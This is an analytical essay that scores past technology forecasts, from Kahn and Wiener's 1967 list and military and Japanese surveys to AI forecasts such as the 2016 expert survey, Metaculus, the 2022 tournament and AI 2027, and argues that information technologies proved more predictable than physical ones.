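The pass mark was stricter than it looks. If seven judges chose "Okay" and one chose "Not Yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. To offset the "Not Yet", one of the other judges had to choose "Bingo". Items that judges interpreted differently therefore tended to fail. The judges agreed most about plainly worded items such as satellite broadcasting and least about vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

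Others who scored the same list reached different totals. Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, found that 49 items had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 had come close. Mullins's team resolved 32 forecasts from the same book and judged 12 of them correct. Rantanen (2007), a Finnish science journalist, judged only about 20 of the hundred correct. He rejected the item on lasers because people use them less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted, although it was one of the four items that Albright's judges rated highest.

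The spread of successes across fields matters more here than the total. Albright divided the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields: infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. Even Rantanen's strict marking seems to fit this pattern. The three successes he quotes are home video recording, business computers and fast photocopying, which all handle information.

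### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of their hundred items one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" that it would happen by 2000. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser accuses them of gross overconfidence because he takes this to mean that 90 to 95 of the items would come true.

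Muehlhauser considers another reading of the sentence. Kahn and Wiener may have agreed only that 90–95% of the items had a great likelihood, which might mean a probability as low as 65%. He rejects this reading because, after the hundred items, they listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one are probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the hundred items were all more likely than these, each had to be above 83%.

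That argument depends on reading a loose phrase as a calculation, and Kahn and Wiener also said that the book was not an attempt to predict the future. But even on the milder reading, giving at least 90 items a 65% chance each means expecting close to 60 successes, which is still well above 45.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident about transport, medicine and energy, but only slightly too confident about computing. Kay argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport, drugs and everyday life, and too little only in electronics. In transport, for example, travellers crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and by jumbo jet in six hours in 1969. In 1999 they still took jumbo jets, although the Hudson Institute had expected giant supersonic ones.

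Kahn and Wiener made a bundling error. They expected hibernation, undersea colonies and cheap computing all to be part of life in 2000, but one cluster of technologies advanced without the others. Being less confident about every forecast would not have prevented this error. Suppose 15 of the hundred items were about computing and 12 of them came true, along with 33 of the other 85. A forecaster who gave every item 90% would have a Brier score of 0.45. Giving every item 45% would cut the score to 0.25, but would make the computing forecasts much too pessimistic. Giving the computing items 80% and the rest 39% would lower it only slightly more, to 0.23. An average score over single events improves very little when a forecaster knows which field will advance, although that knowledge would have mattered a great deal to someone planning for 2000.

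### Military forecasts for 2020

Kahn and Wiener's list comes from a single book, so its pattern could be peculiar to them. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap in other people's forecasts on a different subject. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published during the 1990s, including a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer.

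Ten senior Army scientists marked the statements in their own areas from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Each statement got at least four marks. When marks conflicted, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to the judges who knew the subject best and to clear published evidence.

The test was whether a technology existed, not whether armies had adopted it. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale, or used one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

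| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Platforms, such as vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

Kott and Perconti call the top three categories informational and the other four physical. The 38 informational statements averaged 0.87 and the 43 physical ones 0.65. If statements that were at least half true count as successes, 36 of the 38 informational statements succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time. If half-true statements count as failures, the figures are 32 of 38 and 27 of 43, and the probability rises to 3.5%.

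Those calculations assume that the statements are independent tests, but many aren't. At least 14 of the 81 statements mention drones, for uses such as carrying laser designators, jamming radios and relaying pictures to soldiers. Once armies had cheap, reliable drones, many of these statements were likely to come true together, so the evidence for the gap is weaker than the probabilities suggest. Drones also appear in five of the seven categories, three informational and two physical, so the categories don't reliably show which statements depended on the same technology.

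The lowest score is partly due to contradictory forecasts in the list. Because the sources disagreed, the list includes both a forecast that aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft and a forecast that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. A similar pair covers electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, and these four make up nearly half of the nine statements about weapons for targets in sight. Leaving them out would raise the physical average from 0.65 to between 0.67 and 0.72, so most of the gap would remain.

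Kott and Perconti's average is far higher than the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts more than ten years ahead, but the two teams measured different things. Fye's team required an event to happen close to the predicted date, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, even if it already existed when the forecaster wrote. For example, Kott and Perconti's list includes a 1991 forecast that drones would act as scouts, and American forces used drones that way in the Gulf War the same year.

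Kott and Perconti (2025) repeated the conclusion for the NATO Defense College in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, putting accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". The higher figures in their original audit come from looser definitions. For example, 81% of statements were at least half true. An overall figure like this helps someone decide whether to read forecasts at all, but it is less useful to an army planning a force whose sensors, vehicles and guns have to work together.

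### Fields in Japan's surveys

The Japanese government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that expert panels judged about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys to have been at least partly realised. Information and communications technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did poorly.

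Health, medicine, the environment and life science also did well once the panels counted partial success, so information technology's lead depends somewhat on how success is defined. Twelve panels divided the work, and some of the difference between fields may come from some panels being more lenient than others.

Forecasters in the surveys also made the opposite bundling error, treating developments as separate when they arrived together. Experts forecast a worldwide system for booking travel by 1980, direct access to overseas databanks by 1987, a nationwide exchange for second-hand goods by 1994, and both an electronic library with films and a shared virtual space by 2005. These dates span 25 years. Some specialised systems came early, but most ordinary people got all of these services within about ten years of the web becoming popular, as uses of a single network. The forecasts come from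 different surveys, which explains some of the spread in dates. Still, the experts described many of the internet's uses without describing the internet itself, and a reader of the surveys would have had no reason to expect the services to arrive together.

### What field rates imply about pairs

Success rates by field give a rough estimate of how often two forecasts both come true. The illustrative figures below use rates of 80% for computing, 40% for a typical other field and 45% for the whole list. They assume that, given these rates, the success of one forecast doesn't change the chance that another succeeds.

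| Two forecasts | Both come true | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both about computing | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One about computing, one from a 40% field | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Both from 40% fields | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Any two, using the overall rate | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The chance that two computing forecasts both come true is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For one computing forecast and one from a field where 40% come true, it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A planner who knew only the overall rate would calculate 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, for either pair, which is less than a third of the right figure for two computing forecasts. A plan that needed both cheap computers and cheap communication was therefore much safer than this planner would have thought. If the plan needed cheap computers and a new kind of aircraft, only one of them would have arrived more often than not.

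A list of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs. With 45 successes, both items came true in 990 of those pairs, or 20%. Kahn and Wiener's confidence implied a much higher figure. If two events each have a 90% chance, the chance of both is at least 80%, however the events are related.

These estimates need some care with the military data because the scores measure whether a forecast was accurate rather than whether the technology arrived. At least four of the 81 statements predicted that something, such as battery-driven battlefield vehicles, would not be available, so a correct forecast means the technology was missing. Anyone who wants to know which military technologies arrived together would first have to reverse the scores on those statements.

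### Why forecasts about information did better

Albright credits the long trend towards cheaper and more capable computers. He adds that cheaper technology lets more people experiment with it, and their contributions keep the trend going.

A fast trend also helps forecasters because mistakes about what an application needs cause smaller errors in timing. A tenfold improvement takes about 3.3 doublings, so if a forecaster underestimates the required performance by a factor of ten, the application arrives about 3.3 doubling periods late. Chip performance has doubled roughly every two years, so the delay is about seven years. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, calculated how much energy direct-fire weapons, from bows to tanks, can deliver per second for their weight. This has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s, so the same mistake about a weapon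 would mean a delay of about 50 years. Many computing forecasts may have come true by 2000 even though the forecasters had only a vague idea of what the applications required.

Kott's figures also suggest that a steady trend isn't enough to make forecasts accurate. Direct-fire weapons have followed one for centuries, yet forecasts about weapons for targets in sight were the least accurate category in his audit with Perconti. The trend may be too slow to make up for a bad forecast. Or it may not have applied, since several of those forecasts were about lasers and radio-frequency weapons, which don't fire projectiles.

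The computing questions may also have been easier, since large companies already had computers in 1967. Without a baseline, no one can say how much of the 80% that explains.

Wording probably explains some of the gap too, though vagueness could raise or lower a field's score. A forecast of "multiple applications" for lasers is hard to get wrong. But Albright's pass mark was harder to reach when the judges disagreed, so vague forecasts about fitness or lifestyle could fail because their meaning was unclear. Kott and Perconti dropped the vaguest forecasts, reworded the rest for clarity and still found a gap, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

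Finally, information technologies may face fewer physical and legal obstacles. A company can usually sell accounting software without the consent of governments and neighbours that digging a canal with nuclear explosives would require. Japan's panels recorded why topics had failed, and the reasons differed by field. Technical difficulty accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine, while cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space. Social problems had held up the disposal of high-level nuclear waste.

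In communications, the panels were more likely than in other fields to say that another technology had taken over. For example, the experts had expected a digital telephone network called ISDN to connect almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. Failures like this are configuration errors, and users still got the function from another technology. In medicine, where experts have pushed back the expected date for preventing cancer's spread in every survey, a failure usually meant that patients got neither the predicted technology nor a substitute.

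Legal and commercial obstacles can't explain all of the gap in the military forecasts. Kott and Perconti required only a working system somewhere in the world, so a physical technology could meet their standard without finding a market or getting approval for wide use. Even so, the physical technologies often didn't work. The pattern seems to have continued in recent forecasts, since participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

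### Testing whether arrivals depend on each other

A high success rate for computing forecasts doesn't show that one success made another more likely. If ten forecasts each have an independent 80% chance, about eight will come true. Eight will also come true if eight of the ten need cheap chips, chips do become cheap, and the other two need something that never arrives. The hit rate is the same, but in the second case a halt in chip progress would have made all eight fail.

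If two events each have an 80% chance, the chance of both can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Multiplying the two chances gives 64%, which is right only if the events are independent. For one event at 80% and another at 40%, the range is 20% to 40%.

If falling chip costs explain why forecasts about computing succeeded more often than those in other fields, the computing technologies shared a cause, and a forecaster should expect them to succeed or fail together. If the computing questions were just easier, the technologies may have been unrelated.

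An auditor could test this with results for individual forecasts. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes would first list what each technology needed, such as cheap processors, better batteries or low launch costs. The auditor would then record whether and when each technology arrived, and compare pairs that share a need with pairs of the same field and difficulty that don't. Two independent forecasts with an 80% chance each will have the same outcome 68% of the time, because both succeed in 64% of cases and both fail in 4%. If pairs that share a need match much more often than that, and tend to be early or late together, they probably depend on something in common. To check whether the result could be luck, the auditor could shuffle the outcomes many times among forecasts of the same field and difficulty, and count how many shuffles produce as many matches as the real data.

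Kahn and Wiener's list is too short to show whether they misjudged which technologies would arrive together. If it had 15 computing items and 80% came true, there would be only three failures to learn from. Kott and Perconti printed all their statements but not the score of each one. Japan's first five surveys would be a better source, with 4,320 topics in total, but Yokoo didn't compare forecast dates with actual dates because the actual dates were often hard to establish.

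Even a clear result would not prove that one technology caused another. Mobile phones and digital cameras both needed cheap chips, but either could have arrived without the other. To show causation, the auditor would need cases where one technology was a component of the next, or where a delay to the first also delayed the second.

Several of the military writers said what they thought a technology depended on, in forecasts of the form "if research on Z makes enough progress, X will be available by 2020". Kott and Perconti shortened these to "X will be available", which made them easier to score but removed the forecaster's view that X depended on Z. An auditor studying which technologies arrive together would have to go back to the original texts and score the conditions as well.

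## How forecasts about AI itself have scored

Kott and Perconti had to reword old military forecasts before anyone could score them. Forecasts about AI need less rewording because, since 2016, forecasters have mostly given probabilities or numbers for specific tasks and tests. Many of the forecast dates have now passed.

The results can show whether forecasters misjudged the overall pace of AI or the order in which abilities would arrive. If every ability arrives twice as fast as forecast, halving all the waiting times would correct the forecast. Changing all the waiting times by the same factor would not correct it if forecasters expected robots to fold laundry long before AI could match the best young mathematicians, but the mathematics came first.

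### The 2016 survey

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people in May and June 2016, and 352 replied. One part of the survey covered 32 milestones, from playing Angry Birds to proving new theorems. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. Each researcher who reached this part saw four randomly chosen milestones. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to.

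Grace and colleagues asked researchers in two ways when 32 AI milestones would be feasible. Some researchers said how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions should produce matching answers, but often they didn't. For a song good enough to reach the American Top 40, the median answer was a 50% chance in ten years on the first version and a 27.5% chance on the second. The team averaged the two versions, and on that basis the researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones within a decade.

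### Nine expected and ten reached

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, assessed in February 2023 which of the survey's 32 milestones AI had reached. He used the experts' forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a lab to build whatever was feasible. He judged that AI had reached 10 milestones, though he thought the true number could be from 7 to 15.

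Levermore first gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19 and later corrected it to 0.21. In the corrected version, he also calculated how they would have scored with different dates. Their score would have been 0.26 if every wait were 1.5 times longer (his main text has 0.27) and 0.29 if every wait were 1.5 times shorter. Recalculating the last figure from his table gives only about 0.25, so the experts' advantage may be smaller than he reported, but their own dates still score best.

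Levermore estimates that the experts expected about nine milestones, and ten arrived, so they seem to have judged the overall pace well. The nine is a sum of probabilities, so it doesn't specify which milestones would arrive. Two milestones with a 50% chance each, for example, add one to the total without any prediction of which will arrive. His table shows how the ten were spread.

| Chance the experts gave | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
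|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 8 | 4 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |

Of the eight milestones that the experts thought at least as likely as not, AI had reached only four: winning at poker, sorting very long lists, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects and answering simple factual questions. It had missed three games and folding laundry. AI had also reached six milestones that the experts thought less likely than not, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering harder questions. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

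A stricter check pairs each of the ten reached milestones with each of the 22 others to see which the experts had dated earlier. Counting ties as half, they had put the reached milestone first in 61% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of that advantage comes from four milestones that they rightly considered distant, such as writing a bestseller. Without those four, the figure is 52%. The experts could tell the very hard tasks from the rest, but their dates for the other 28 were almost no help in predicting which would come first.

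Levermore judged the experts more favourably. He shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, got a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest. But he reports only one shuffle, and it scored worse than average. Because he rounded nearly every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, the average score over all shuffles can be calculated, and it is about 0.27. Between 5% and 11% of shuffles would do at least as well as the experts, depending on whether the most distant forecasts count as zero or 10%. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance would have matched the experts' score of 0.21, although nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right figure. The rounding is unfair to the experts, since it treats a 12% forecast and a 49% forecast alike. Even so, their score mostly reflects a good estimate of how many milestones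 would be met.

### The same milestones in December 2026

The survey's ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. The table below covers nine of the 32 milestones and one task, driving a truck, from a separate set of questions about jobs. The median years combine answers to both versions of the question, while the chances come only from researchers who gave probabilities. Levermore made the last systematic check on games and robots, so a task he found unmet counts as undecided here unless later evidence settles it.

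| Task | Median forecast | Chance by mid-2026 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | 90% | Undecided |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 55% | Undecided: robots fold clothes, but speed is in doubt |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2022 | 70% | Undecided: close in 2019 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 50% | Reached |
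| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 50% | Reached |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 57.5% | Undecided |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 25% | Reached |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | 50% | Undecided: driverless on some routes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 5% | Reached in 2025 |
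| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 5% | Undecided: proofs yes, devising unclear |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student had scored 90. AI has since proved theorems well above the standard of a top journal, but the last milestone also requires it to come up with the theorems, routinely and without help. The American company Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but this falls short of replacing truck drivers in general.

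StarCraft, by contrast, is undecided because labs lost interest in the game before public results could settle the question. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it didn't play from a video of the screen, which the milestone requires, and DeepMind then moved on to other problems. A large lab could quite possibly meet the milestone within a year if it tried, which would make it feasible by the survey's definition.

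The experts' order looks much better or worse depending on how such cases are counted. Pairing each of the four reached tasks with each of the six undecided ones gives 24 pairs, and the experts put the reached task first in only nine. If both games count as feasible, they were right in 16 of 24. These ten tasks were also chosen to cover different fields, so neither figure is strong evidence about all 32.

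The mathematics forecast is harder to excuse because the experts misjudged how mathematics compared with folding laundry, and underestimating the overall pace of AI can't explain that. Their median date for AI matching the best Putnam competition entrants was 28 years after their median date for robots folding laundry at a shop worker's speed. AI reached the Putnam milestone in 2025, when the robots that companies were showing still folded clothes more slowly than a practised person. The wait for the Putnam milestone was about 28% of the forecast wait. If every wait had shrunk to 28% of its forecast, robots would have reached the laundry milestone by early 2018.

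### Forecasts that don't fit together

The same survey also contains an error that can be detected without knowing any outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was an even chance within 45 years. They asked the others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the combined forecast for an even chance was 122 years. But a machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second event can't come later than the first.

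The medians differ even more over shorter periods. AI Impacts reports that researchers gave a median 10% chance of machines doing every task within twenty years, but a 0.01% chance of machines doing every job in that time. Different people answered the two questions, but the team had divided them at random, so chance is unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap. The people asked about jobs had first considered particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, which may have made full automation seem further away. Each forecast looks reasonable alone, but anyone who used both in one plan would be assuming something impossible.

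*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the survey in late 2019, with similar results. Researchers now expected several milestones sooner. The median date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. (Grace and colleagues had published 2049 for the 2016 answers, but Zhang's team combined the individual forecasts differently.) The dates for LEGO assembly and the Top 40 song also moved earlier. But the date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2058 to 2060, even though the new definition was easier to meet. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, which could be chance in so small a group.

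These researchers may have decided that writing novels was easier than they had thought and revealed little about intelligence in general, which is a consistent view. Or they may have failed to connect the two forecasts. A survey with separate questions about each milestone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of the 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had given a range of possible values for each question, and Prieto checked where in that range the true value fell. If forecasters are unbiased, about half of the true values should fall in the upper half of their ranges and about a tenth in the top tenth.

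The 69 questions passed this test as a group but not when divided by subject. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. These opposite errors cancelled out in the combined result, much as the missed games and the unexpected language abilities did in Levermore's total.

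Prieto warns against reading too much into the difference between subjects. The largest misses on hardware came from jumps in graphics chip prices, which were probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Some questions were about supercomputers that have little to do with AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Still, he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks up to then.

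He also found that only about 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over all the possible values. Even a good forecaster can have a rate this low. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus pointed out that someone who knew the exact odds for the sum of two dice would beat an even spread only two times in three, because the rest of the time an unlikely total comes up, and they would have rightly given it a lower probability than the even spread did.

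Metaculus had earlier objected to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were "near chance". The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, which beats the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But if about 30% of the events happened, always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included experts on the tournament's subjects and superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

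| Outcome reached | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four measures, which suggests that they misjudged the pace of progress. This is weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because language models produced all four results. The forecasters were not asked how closely they thought the outcomes were linked. The superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen if the outcomes were independent, and 2.3% if they were as closely linked as the figures allow.

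The four measures also provide little evidence about the order in which AI abilities arrive, since all of them involve reading or mathematics. A forecaster who expected just as much progress in household robots would have been wrong, but these questions don't cover robots.

The forecasters did get the order wrong across fields. Information technology again advanced faster than they expected, and physical technology advanced more slowly. They were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

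The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. In both fields, they expected more progress than the superforecasters did. The experts may have understood AI better, but people who work on a technology may also tend to be optimistic about it, in which case the AI experts' greater accuracy was luck. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

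Neither group's members did better, on average, than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend. The two simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely disasters or quantities that change slowly. The result covers all the subjects together, so it doesn't establish that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold medal.

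The institute had also hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-range views to trust. So far it hasn't, because participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Another group of forecasters predicted the pace of benchmark progress nearly correctly. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people, many of whom were early in their careers and expected very capable AI soon, predicted several figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

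| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

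Forecasts for the five benchmarks were too high on one, too low on two and nearly exact on the other two. The largest errors gave a wrong picture of AI's relative strengths. Forecasters expected AI to score 26 points higher on repairing software than on hacking, but its hacking score was slightly higher. Some forecasters had thought companies would hesitate to report high hacking scores. Anyone who relied on these forecasts would have been poorly prepared for AI's hacking ability.

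They made a similar mistake about OpenAI's ratings of dangerous abilities. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity and 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, but only 30% for help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

Revenue was the biggest surprise, at nearly double the forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament had made the opposite errors, underestimating benchmarks and slightly overestimating economic measures. A forecaster who corrected for those errors by raising benchmark forecasts and lowering economic ones would have done worse in 2025.

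Epoch AI also found that forecasters who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter for everything else AI might do.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters. In August and September 2025, it asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel [LEAP], *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

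OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but it was much less successful at predicting when. If the chance is the same every year, the forecast implies about 6% per year, and the solution came roughly a year after the survey. One event with a 6% chance doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, but the panel's other result so far also suggests that its timing was off.

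That result concerns the research organisation METR's measure of how long a software task an AI can complete 80% of the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was an hour and a half. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount the median expert expected over eight months.

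The panel has started to raise its estimates of AI's impact by 2040. Participants rated that impact on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

A median can also hide disagreement within a panel. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers also objected to the wording of a question about scenarios for AI progress. They said people answering it were predicting what the panel would later conclude, which isn't the same as estimating how likely a scenario is. The institute then revised its description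 of the result.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Todd included his own forecasts, which predicted slower progress than occurred. However, anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate over eighteen months of rapid progress, and company leaders have commercial reasons to predict it. Telling whether they have any foresight would require scoring their forecasts over a slower period.

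### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. It describes how AI might take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and it contains many checkable figures. In early 2026 the group checked the figures for 2025 and concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on them was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

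The 65% is an average of very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule. AI was speeding up AI research less than in the scenario, mainly because its authors now thought they had overestimated the initial speedup.

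The average also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and counting each prediction equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The 65% figure averages over categories instead, to give more weight to what AI can do and less to how many chips it runs on. That choice is defensible, but it means the figure doesn't describe progress in any particular ability.

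They then used the figure to push back the dates of the scenario's later events. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from full automation of coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. This adjusts the pace but not the order of events. It works if the abilities in the scenario all lag by about the same amount, which the grading doesn't support.

Later data raised the estimate of the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the grading, put it at about 75% in July 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% in August.

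Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) also revised their own forecasts. They call an AI an automated coder if a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's dates got later during 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and by August it was November 2027.

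The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model.

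All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Kokotajlo previously had the earliest forecast for the superhuman researcher, with only an even chance before 2029.

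These forecasts can't be scored yet, and their main support is weaker than the change in dates suggests. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Several of the simpler projections in the November update agree on late 2027 or the first half of 2028, but they rely heavily on what Anthropic and its staff report about their own work. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, these projections will all be wrong.

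Within a year, the group's forecasts have proved both too fast and too slow. In February, most of its figures were behind the scenario, including the one for AI's help with research. By November, that help was ahead of the scenario. Applying a single multiplier for the pace of AI in February would have pushed back the forecast for research help, making it less accurate.

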